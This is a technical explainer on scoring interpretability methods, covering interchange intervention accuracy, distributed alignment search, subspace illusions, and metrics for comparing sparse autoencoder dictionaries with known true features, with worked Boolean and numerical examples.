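Suppose the inputs are three bits and the algorithm is

V = x₁ AND x₂

Y = V OR x₃

There are eight inputs, so there are 64 ordered pairs. After a swap, the algorithm's output is V(s) OR x₃(b), because only V comes from the source.

Suppose we test a place that has no effect on the network's output. The network's answer stays at V(b) OR x₃(b), which is wrong only if x₃(b) is 0 and V differs between the two inputs. Four bases have x₃ = 0. One of them, 110, has V = 1 and gives a wrong answer with each of the six sources that have V = 0. The other three have V = 0, and each gives a wrong answer with the two sources that have V = 1. That makes 12 errors among the 64 pairs, so IIA is 52/64, or 81.25%.

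Next, suppose the place carries only x₁, while x₂ reaches the output by another route. After the swap, the network computes (x₁(s) AND x₂(b)) OR x₃(b). Its output is wrong when x₃(b) is 0, x₁(s) is 1 and x₂ differs between base and source. Each of the four bases with x₃ = 0 has two such sources, so there are eight errors and IIA is 87.5%.

The scores are very different when we count only the 12 pairs where the swap should change the algorithm's output. Swapping at the place with no effect gives the right output for none of them, while swapping at the place that carries x₁ gives the right output for six, or 50%.

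A third option is to swap a part of the network that all information passes through, such as a whole layer. The network then gives its answer for the source input.

| What the place carries | All 64 pairs | 12 pairs that should change | 52 pairs that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 81% | 0% | 100% |
| x₁ only | 88% | 50% | 96% |
| The whole input | 63% | 75% | 60% |
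| V | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Baselines and the choice of pairs

IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline, and a natural one is the score from intervening at a location that has no effect on the output. This baseline equals 1 minus the share of pairs where the swap should change the output, so it can be very high for a variable that rarely matters. If the swap should change the output on 2% of pairs, an intervention with no effect scores 98%.

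One correction is to rescale the score:

corrected IIA = (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This gives 0% for the place with no effect and 33% for the place that carries x₁. The place that carries everything scores −100% because intervening there causes twice as many errors as doing nothing.

Scoring only the pairs that should change doesn't penalise a swap for changing too much. On the 12 pairs, the place that carries the whole input scores higher than the place that carries x₁, but on all 64 it scores lowest. Averaging the scores for the two kinds of pair gives 50% for a swap with no effect, 73% for x₁ and 67% for the whole input. The average is easier to interpret than the raw IIA because a swap with no effect always scores 50%, but the two separate scores are more informative than their average.

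The pairs also determine which wrong hypotheses the test can rule out. If every input in the sample had x₂ = 1, V and x₁ would always be equal, and the place that carries x₁ would score 100%. Drawing more pairs from that sample would not reveal the mistake.

### Checking the places outside the map

IIA tests only the parts of the network that the map assigns to a variable. Other parts can help compute the output without lowering the score as much as one would expect. Strict IIA tests those other parts by measuring the share of activation swaps there that leave the network's output unchanged.

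In the Boolean example, suppose we map V to the place that carries x₁ and leave out the route that carries x₂. Swapping x₂ changes the output if x₃(b) is 0, x₁(b) is 1 and x₂ differs between the two inputs. This happens on eight of the 64 input pairs, so strict IIA at that place is 87.5%. These failures are useful because they show where the missing information travels.

Gupta and colleagues trained the main InterpBench models until both IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on validation data. For comparison, they trained networks on the same 16 tasks without the loss that keeps components outside the intended circuits inert. In these networks, some of those components had large effects on the output.

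Strict IIA swaps components outside the circuit one at a time, so a perfect score doesn't rule out groups of them that affect the output only when swapped together. Neither IIA nor Strict IIA can locate a step more precisely than the map from the circuit to the model does. In InterpBench's IOI model, each of the circuit's three steps maps to a whole layer, so a perfect IIA doesn't show which of the layer's four heads performs the step.

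### Learning which subspace to swap

A network need not keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes x₁ AND x₂ from two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs.

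Suppose the algorithm has one variable for each input, and we map x₁ to h₁. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), taking x₁ from the source should make the output "true". But swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Over all pairs, mapping each variable to one neuron gives an IIA of 94%.

The two neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activation back, swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. They sum to 1.88, so the answer is "true". This map has an IIA of 100%. The network represents the variables, but along directions that don't match any single neuron.

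Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The experimenter chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to swap. The swap is

h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations and P projects onto the chosen subspace. Everything outside that subspace keeps its base value. DAS compares the network's output after the swap with the algorithm's output and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed. A later version, Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* introduced (*Interpretability at Scale* (2023)), also learns how many dimensions to swap. Another formulation, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), reserves a separate subspace for activity that does not affect the behaviour.

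Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The natural algorithm has two variables, one for each comparison. For this algorithm, DAS found a map in the first layer with an IIA of 100%, while the best map from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. An alternative algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object never scored above 55%. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat optimistic, but the gap between the two algorithms is too large for that to explain.

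### A perfect score for the wrong description

The same paper reports a more troubling result for BERT, which Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Their algorithm first computes whether one word entails the other, then reverses the answer if the sentence contains a negation. DAS found a subspace for the entailment relation in layer 9 with an IIA of 100%.

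They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace and found that the subspace split into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace that seemed to store the relation between the words therefore stored their identities, from which the network could still compute the relation later.

In the Boolean example, a place can score perfectly on IIA before the network has computed V. Suppose the place stores x₁ and x₂ side by side, and a later component computes their AND. Swapping the place's contents brings in both bits from the source input, so the output is V(s) OR x₃(b) on all 64 pairs and IIA for V is 100%. This score shows that the place contains enough information to determine V and that its effect on the output depends only on V. To find out whether the network has already computed V, one has to try splitting the place, as Geiger and colleagues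 did. In the equality network, the subspace for the first comparison did not split this way. Its score for the identity of the first object was about 50%, which is chance.

### Results on larger language models

MIB's track for locating causal variables uses IIA as the score on every task except IOI. Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with methods that choose among existing directions. These use desiderata-based masking (DBM) to learn which dimensions of a vector to swap, where the dimensions can be neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or SAE latents. Swapping the whole vector serves as a control.

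The variables include the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the carried digit in two-digit addition, and the continent and country of a city. For example, if the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the base carries a 1 and the source does not, so taking the carry from the source should change the base's answer from 42 to 32.

Arad and colleagues report two new methods from one team in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. One adds tanh, a simple non-linear function, to DAS, and the other adds a small neural network. The table gives IIA in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

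| Method | Answer position | Carried digit | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| DBM, neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| DBM, principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| DBM, SAE latents | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |
| DAS with tanh | – | 53 (65) | 84 (89) | 70 (79) |
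| DAS with a small network | 81 (94) | – | 83 (89) | 70 (78) |

DAS does best among the original methods, as expected, since it is the only one that learns its directions from the algorithm. SAE latents do no better than neurons overall. The new methods improve accuracy substantially on cities, less on answer position, and not at all on the carried digit.

The baseline for these scores depends on the pairs. For cities, half the prompts ask about the attribute being swapped and half ask about another. An intervention with no effect should get roughly the second half right and score about 50%. DAS's average of 58% for country is only a little better than this baseline, while the newer methods' 70% is a substantial improvement.

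For addition, half the pairs are random and half always require a change in the output. Random pairs require a change about half the time, so doing nothing would score about 25% on the mixture. Against that baseline, 54% shows some success. But swapping the whole vector can pass the pairs that always require a change. For example, with base 17 + 75 and source 11 + 71, removing the carry from the base changes its answer from 92 to 82, which is also the source's answer. Only the random pairs can therefore distinguish the carried digit from the complete sum.

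The multiple-choice pairs separate variables better. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base, with the letter D, and second in the source, where the choices have the letters Q, R, S and T. Swapping in the source's answer position should produce B, the second letter in the base. Swapping in the source's answer letter should produce R, so the same place can't satisfy both predictions.

The average across layers can understate a method's accuracy because it includes layers where the network may not have computed the variable yet. The best layer's score avoids this problem, but it tends to overstate accuracy because it is the highest of many scores.

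IOI is scored instead by the mean squared error between the logit difference the algorithm predicts and the one the network produces. Mueller and colleagues looked for two variables, the position and the identity of the repeated name, in four attention heads of GPT-2 Small. DAS had errors of 2.20 and 2.08, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole heads. These errors are weaker evidence for the algorithm than they might seem, because the researchers fitted its predictions to the results of earlier swaps.

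A low score is especially ambiguous in an ordinary language model, where nobody knows whether the variable exists. For the carried digit, scores were at chance in Gemma 2 2B, and Llama showed what Mueller and colleagues call "only faint signs of success". They suggest that these models may have no such variable or may store it non-linearly. A low score here may therefore count against the proposed algorithm, whereas in an InterpBench model it would count against the method.

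### What 80% can mean

The theory allows for imperfect matches. In the version Geiger and colleagues use, an algorithm with an IIA of 80% is an 80% approximate abstraction on average. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also uses IIA to measure approximate abstraction. IIA is therefore well defined, but very different networks can have the same score.

The place may hold the right variable imprecisely. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes x₁ AND x₂. One neuron is 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, the other is 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. With one neuron mapped to each input, IIA is 81.25%, because six of 32 swaps give the wrong answer. In all six, the sum is 0.95 or 1.00 when it should be just above 1. A single training step raised IIA to 100%. In the earlier Boolean example, a place that did nothing also scored 81.25%.

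The place may instead hold a different variable that often agrees with the right one, in which case the errors follow a pattern. All eight errors at the place that carries x₁ come from pairs in which x₂ differs, so checking the values of x₂ would quickly show what the place is missing.

The algorithm may also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Before IIA became the usual score, Geiger and colleagues measured this by finding the largest set of inputs in which swaps between every two members work in both directions. They also required at least one of those swaps to change the algorithm's output, so that a place with no effect would not count. For the place that carries x₁, the largest such set has five of the eight inputs: the four with x₂ = 1 (where x₁ and V are equal) and 001.

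The size of the largest consistent set can separate cases that have the same IIA. Suppose IIA is 80% over all pairs of 1,000 inputs. If the algorithm works perfectly on one group of inputs and every swap involving an input outside it fails, that group has about 894 members, because 0.894² is about 0.8. If instead a random 20% of swaps fail, the largest consistent set has only about 20 members. Only the first result would support using the algorithm on a known range of inputs.

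Geiger and colleagues used the measure in their work on sentence relations, with 1,000 examples and a million swaps at each location. For almost every variable in their algorithm, the sets were much larger in BERT, which scored 88% on the task, than in a simpler network that scored 46%.

A researcher can also combine several algorithms, each for its own group of inputs, but every extra group makes a perfect score easier to reach. If each input has its own group, it can only be swapped with itself, which changes nothing, so any algorithm that gives the right answers scores 100% at any place. The researcher therefore needs a rule for grouping inputs that can be stated without looking at the swap results, and should report what share of all input pairs falls within the groups.

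### Subspace illusions

Swapping values in a learned subspace can also change the output as predicted without showing what the network normally does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens when the subspace is a single direction.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. No later component uses the first, so the output depends only on the second. The activation is (1, 0) on the source input and (−1, 0) on the base input, so only the first coordinate differs between them.

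Swapping the first coordinate has no effect because nothing reads it. Swapping the second has no effect because it doesn't change. Swapping the whole activation has no effect either. But now swap along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's projection on v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the new activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, which can change the output. The swap used information from a coordinate that has no effect on the output to activate one that is normally inactive. DAS searches for directions that change the output in the desired way, so it can find v, with a high IIA.

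Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small. DAS returned a direction in an MLP that seemed to carry the position of names in IOI prompts, although this MLP contributes almost nothing to the published circuit. They found the same effect when models recall facts, and argue that it explains why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that does not store it.

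They also think the illusion is likely to be common, because an MLP's hidden layer has many directions that its output weights ignore, which leaves many ways for this kind of combination to arise. They consider the residual stream safer. In IOI, they found another direction for the position of names that did hold up in experiments other than the swap, so they object only to relying on the swap alone.

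One defence of DAS is that part of a correct direction can also have no effect on later components. Suppose the source is (1, 1), the base is (−1, −1), and the output again depends only on the second coordinate. Swapping along the same diagonal now turns the base into (1, 1), as it should. The direction is not misleading, even though half of the squared length of v still lies along a coordinate that doesn't affect the output, so the presence of such a component is not enough to reject a direction.

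A better check is to remove the ignored part and repeat the swap. The effect survives in this second example but disappears in the illusory one, because the second coordinate there is the same on both inputs. It also helps to swap the whole activation, since a strong effect from a subspace is suspicious when its whole component has none. This is not conclusive evidence of an illusion, because the component could hold two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely in so many MLPs.

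The illusion also matters less when the goal is only to control the output, because a normally silent direction may work perfectly well for that. But such a direction is an error if the method is being scored on whether it found the variable that the network uses, even though it scores well on IIA.

### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. With such a map, we could learn nothing about the network from a perfect IIA.

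For example, suppose a hidden layer has a different activation for each of the eight three-bit inputs, and its unused activations include some that lead to each answer. The map can translate each activation into a label for the input plus the value of any two-valued variable, even one that has nothing to do with how the network works. Only eight of the 16 combinations of value and label occur on real inputs. The map can translate each of the other eight back into an unused activation that gives whatever answer the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds because the map contains a list of the right answers.

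The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store features as directions. This prevents such a lookup table, but IIA then depends on that assumption, which it doesn't test. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map will miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

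Linear maps can overfit too, since specifying a 256-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768-dimensional activations takes 131,072 numbers. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour from random structure. The small networks support that reading, but because DAS raised IIA in the large ones, papers should report a high IIA alongside the score of an untrained network of the same size.

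The shared-task results show how hard it is to tell from IIA alone whether a method found the model's own variable or learned to construct it. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps may find features that are not in the model, and call for more validation of the new methods. The version with only tanh did about as well on cities as the version with a small network, which suggests that the gains don't depend on the more flexible map, but either version could still have constructed the variable. A direct test would run both methods on a trained model, an untrained one, and one built to use a different algorithm for the same task, with the type of map fixed in advance and new inputs for scoring. If the map is finding the model's own variable, only the first model should score well.

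## Matching learned features to true features

In distributed alignment search, the researcher names a variable and the method searches for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without such a target and produces thousands of directions in no particular order. Researchers who generated the activations know the true directions and can check how many the SAE's dictionary contains. They must first match latents to features, and the scores differ mainly in how they do this matching. All of these scores are structural, so testing whether a network uses a feature still requires interventions.

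### Scores based on direction

The starting point is the cosine similarity between a latent's direction d and a true feature's direction v:

cos(d, v) = (d · v) / (‖d‖ × ‖v‖)

It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Let s(j, i) be the absolute value of this similarity for latent j and feature i, with L latents and N features in all. The main scores are:

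- latent-side MMCS (mean max cosine similarity) = (1/L) × Σⱼ maxᵢ s(j, i)
- feature-side MMCS = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(j, i)
- MCC (mean correlation coefficient) = (1/min(L, N)) × the largest total similarity of any one-to-one matching
- recovery rate = the share of features whose best match reaches a threshold τ
- uniqueness = the number of different features that are some latent's best match, divided by L

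Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun used feature-side MMCS in the 2022 interim report from Conjecture and noted its weakness: it ignores redundant copies of a feature. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* used it again the next year. MCC lets each latent and each feature count only once. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) adopted MCC in *Position* from independent component analysis, an older set of methods for separating mixed signals. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every possibility.

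Taking the absolute value counts a latent that points the opposite way from a feature as a match. This is harmless in Song and colleagues' synthetic data, where a feature's strength can be negative. But if strengths are always positive, as in SynthSAEBench, the score should keep the sign. An ordinary SAE cannot give a latent a negative strength, so a latent pointing the opposite way cannot represent the feature.

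### One set of similarities, five scores

Suppose three latents have these absolute similarities to three true features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latent 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Latent 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-side MMCS | (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.82 |
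| Feature-side MMCS | (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.55) / 3 | 0.70 |
| MCC | (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.55) / 3 | 0.57 |
| Recovery rate at 0.9 | Feature 1 only | 1/3 |
| Uniqueness | Best matches are features 1, 1 and 2 | 2/3 |

Latent-side MMCS is the highest because latents 1 and 2 are both matched to feature 1, and the average doesn't reflect how poorly the dictionary covers feature 3. Feature-side MMCS counts feature 1 once, but it uses latent 3 twice, as the best match for features 2 and 3. MCC matches latents to features one-to-one. Latent 1 is matched to feature 1, so latent 2 is matched to one of the remaining features, and its similarity to that feature is only 0.20.

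The best matching pairs latent 3 with feature 3, although latent 3 is closer to feature 2. The total is 1.70 with this pairing and 1.65 if latents 2 and 3 swap features, because latent 2, a poor match for both features, is slightly closer to feature 2. The best matching therefore does not always pair a latent with its nearest feature, and a researcher who wants to know what a latent represents should look at its whole row.

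The recovery rate of one third discards the partial matches for features 2 and 3. Counting latents instead of features would give two thirds, because latents 1 and 2 both reach 0.9 for the same feature. Uniqueness is also two thirds, but it ignores how good the best match is, so it counts latent 3 as a success at 0.60 and would do so at 0.06.

### Being active on the right inputs

A latent can point in the right direction and still switch on at the wrong times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore match each latent to its most similar feature and treat it as a detector for that feature:

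precision = inputs where both are active / inputs where the latent is active

recall = inputs where both are active / inputs where the feature is active

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A latent counts as active whenever its strength is above zero, and each score is averaged over all latents. True features that no latent matches don't enter the average, so F1 can be high even when the dictionary misses many of them.

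MCC, which scores feature directions, can rise while F1, which scores when features are active, falls. This happened for every kind of SAE when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more between inputs. According to them, the variation makes a direction easier to find but makes the weakest activations hard to tell from interference by other features. Letting more latents be active at once raises recall and lowers precision.

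The best SAE on SynthSAEBench had an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The SAE gets no labels, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that the activations contain enough information for a simple detector to do much better.

### What random directions would score

Even a random dictionary contains some latents that happen to lie near a true feature. For n random directions in D dimensions, the best absolute similarity to a given feature is roughly √(2 ln n / D). It rises slowly with the size of the dictionary and falls faster with the number of dimensions. The formula overestimates in small spaces, so it is safer to simulate. More exact calculations give approximately:

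| Random directions | Dimensions | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.37 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 |

The last row agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who report an average similarity of 0.15 between each of their true features and its nearest neighbour.

The first row is the size of Song and colleagues' main synthetic experiment, which had 16 true features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared a standard SAE with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. TopK had an MCC of 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63. One-to-one matching lowers the chance level slightly below 0.68. Matching each latent in turn to the best remaining feature would give random directions an average of about 0.58, and the best matching can't score lower. Chance is therefore between 0.58 and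 0.68, so the standard SAE's 0.63, which looks like a partial success without that baseline, is no better than random directions would score.

The other scores have chance levels too. If a dictionary has as many latents as there are features and each latent's nearest feature is random, uniqueness is about 63%, close to the two thirds in the example. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, it is about 88%. A latent that is always on gets a high F1 for common features, because its recall is 1 and its precision equals the feature's frequency. For a feature active on 40% of inputs, its F1 is 0.57.

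### Choosing a threshold

A recovery threshold should be higher than nearly all the best matches from random dictionaries of the same size. That is easy to satisfy in a space of several hundred dimensions, so it matters more that the threshold excludes latents that mix features. A latent halfway between two features at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to both. A latent that mixes them in a ratio of 3 to 1 has a similarity of 0.949 to the stronger one. A threshold of 0.8 excludes the first latent but accepts the second, which a threshold of 0.95 barely excludes. Squaring the similarity helps in choosing a threshold because it gives the share of the latent's squared length that lies along the feature. That share is 90% at a similarity of 0.95, 64% at 0.8 and 49% at 0.7.

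The distribution of similarities may also help in choosing a threshold. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries from different training runs and found two peaks in this distribution, one of close matches and one of poor ones. They set their threshold at 0.7. When the peaks are far apart, small changes to the threshold affect few results.

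Without such a gap, the choice of threshold can determine the result. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on activations made from 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. In the best setting of the main experiment, 3.6% of features had their own latent at a similarity threshold of 0.95, while about 13% had some latent at 0.90. In another setting, the figures were 0.5% and 9%. Researchers should fix the threshold beforehand and also report either the recovery rate at several other thresholds or the full distribution of best-match similarities.

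### Split, merged and absorbed features

An unmatched feature may be missing altogether, or the dictionary may contain it in another form. Plascencia gives exact tests for two such forms:

- A feature is split if at least two latents that are ever active have a similarity of 0.95 or more to it.
- A latent u merges features i and k if it lies within 0.05 of a combination αvᵢ + βvₖ, with α and β both at least 0.1, and its similarity to each feature is at most 0.9.

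Latent 3 in the example fails the merger test, although it resembles a merger of features 2 and 3. If those features are at right angles, its distance from their closest combination is √(1 − 0.60² − 0.55²), or 0.58, so about a third of its squared length lies outside their span. Latents 1 and 2 narrowly fail to count as a split because latent 2 reaches only 0.90.

Absorption is a failure that arises when one feature never occurs without another. Suppose "animal" is active on 100 inputs and "dog" on 30 of those, each with a strength of 1, and their directions a and d are at right angles. On the dog inputs, the sparsity penalty is lower for a single latent along a + d, with a strength of 1.41, than for two correct latents, whose strengths sum to 2. The dictionary then contains one latent along a, which is active only on animals other than dogs, and one along a + d, which is active on dogs.

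Here the direction score is lower for one latent and the activity score is lower for the other. The "animal" latent has a similarity of 1 to its feature but is inactive on the 30 dogs, so its recall is 70% and its F1 is 0.82. The joint latent has a similarity of only 0.71 to "dog" but is active on exactly the right inputs, so its F1 as a dog detector is 1. The pair has an MCC of 0.85 and a recovery rate of one half at a threshold of 0.9. Neither number shows that one latent has the wrong direction and the other is active on the wrong inputs.

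One way to give partial credit for a split feature is to combine all the latents that match it into one detector. If one "dog" latent is active on 15 of 30 dog inputs and another is active on the other 15, each has 50% recall and together they have 100%. Combining two redundant latents that are always active together would not raise recall. But combining enough latents can raise recall to 100% for almost any feature, so the report should give the combined detector's precision and the number of latents in it. When a latent merges two features equally, the squared similarity gives each feature half credit. As with partial credit for circuits, counting matched, split, merged and missing features separately is clearer than adding up the credit.

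### Dictionaries of the wrong width

Suppose a dictionary consists of exact copies of 4,096 of the 16,384 true directions in SynthSAEBench. Latent-side MMCS, MCC and uniqueness are all 1, but the recovery rate is 25% and feature-side MMCS is about 0.35. MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of true features, whichever is smaller, so it resembles precision when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are true features, and recall when it has more.

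In practice, a narrow dictionary rarely learns a clean subset of the true features. It can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features that often occur together, so that one latent partly covers several of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want training methods that avoid this mixing even when there are too few latents for all the features.

A wide dictionary has the opposite problem. Conjecture's SAEs recovered nearly all of 512 true features with dictionaries one to eight times that size, and MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. But with eight times as many latents as features, up to seven eighths of the dictionary could be spurious without lowering feature-side MMCS, recovery or MCC. Most of the latents someone saw while browsing the dictionary would then match no true feature. Only latent-side scores would reveal this, so a report needs both latent-side and feature-side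 scores.

Extra width can still help training. In Plascencia's experiment, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. It also produced the only splits in the main experiment, in 5 of 20 runs.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Researchers can always measure how well an SAE reconstructs a real model's activations. The usual score is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high score means that the SAE has found the true features. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active.

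When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, recovered 3 of 3,200 at a threshold of 0.8. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, also recovered almost none, as did the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to each rebuild the input on their own. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

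In the second version, some features were much rarer than others, with frequencies ranging from about 1 input in 16 down to 1 in 300,000. Explained variance was 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Across both versions, the three weaker designs had an explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73.

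Those recovery rates give equal weight to a feature seen once in 300,000 inputs and one seen once in 16. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. A recovery rate weighted by frequency would therefore be far higher, especially for TopK. The weighted rate would be useful for describing what the activations usually contain, while the unweighted rate is better for someone looking for rare features.

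An explained variance of 0.71 is also fairly low for data without noise, since the true directions with the right strengths would explain all of the variance. Plascencia's SAEs are clearer evidence because they reconstructed the data almost perfectly. In 200 training runs across ten settings, none recovered all the features, none merged any, and the average share of matched features was at most 3.6% in any setting. Another 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure covered 165 settings, and the average share reached at most 4.6%. Doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing. The dictionaries still did better than chance, with a median best match that averaged between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the setting, compared with a chance level of about 0.37.

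The near-perfect reconstruction is less surprising given how many latents were active. The data had between four and eight active features per input, on average, while the SAEs had at least 75 active latents. In 64 dimensions, 64 suitable directions are enough to rebuild any activation exactly, whatever the true features are. (Plascencia counts any strength above 10⁻⁸ as active, so some of the 75 may have been negligible.)

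So Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs were about as sparse as the truth but not accurate, and Plascencia's were accurate but not sparse. A result that Song and colleagues adapt from earlier mathematical work covers the case where an SAE is both. If two dictionaries rebuild the data exactly with at most k active latents per input, and different combinations of k latents always give different activations, then the dictionaries are the same apart from the order and scale of their directions. The proof needs a suitably chosen set of

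k × C(n, k)²

inputs, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 latents with three active, this is 940,800 inputs, and Song and colleagues trained on 50,000. For 3,200 latents with 20 active, it is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice, as TopK's success in small experiments suggests. The theorem does explain why accuracy and sparsity together are much better evidence than accuracy alone. For a real model, unfortunately, nobody knows how sparse the true features are.

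The theorem also does not apply to a dictionary with fewer latents than there are true features, and there reconstruction accuracy can be misleading even at a fixed sparsity. On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones missed, had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while their MCC and F1 fell, because the latents were fitting the overlap between features instead of the features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, although the same design recovered almost nothing in Korznikov and colleagues' first test. The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither shows how good Matryoshka SAEs are in general.

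Korznikov and colleagues also ran a check that works without true features. They trained SAEs on real language models while holding some part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how interpretable the latents are, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting known concepts with single latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour. Their explained variance was 0.79 compared with 0.85.

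In one baseline, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. With 73,728 uniformly random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the best starting match for any given feature would be about 0.1, and training could raise it to 0.68 at most. The dictionary's recovery rate at a threshold of 0.8 would therefore be practically zero, yet it did about as well on the usual tests as a dictionary trained without the constraint. Those tests therefore can't replace a comparison with true features.

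### Agreement between training runs

Another substitute is to train several SAEs and check whether they find the same directions. According to Conjecture's report, a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so dictionaries that agree are probably right. Song and colleagues measure agreement with the MCC between two learned dictionaries, which they call pairwise MCC, and argue that researchers should report it routinely.

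Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Using each latent's nearest neighbour instead of one-to-one matching made hardly any difference, which suggests that redundant copies were not the main reason latents went unmatched.

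Song and colleagues are more optimistic, because they reached a pairwise MCC of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is an average similarity, so it does not mean that the runs shared 80% of their latents. For example, if 75% of the latents matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35, the average would be 0.80. The papers do disagree about TopK. It was the more consistent design in Song and colleagues' synthetic data, but Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, also rate TopK as inconsistent. They prove that their own training method recovers every true feature when the data follow their statistical model, but on real language models they too have to rely on consistency.

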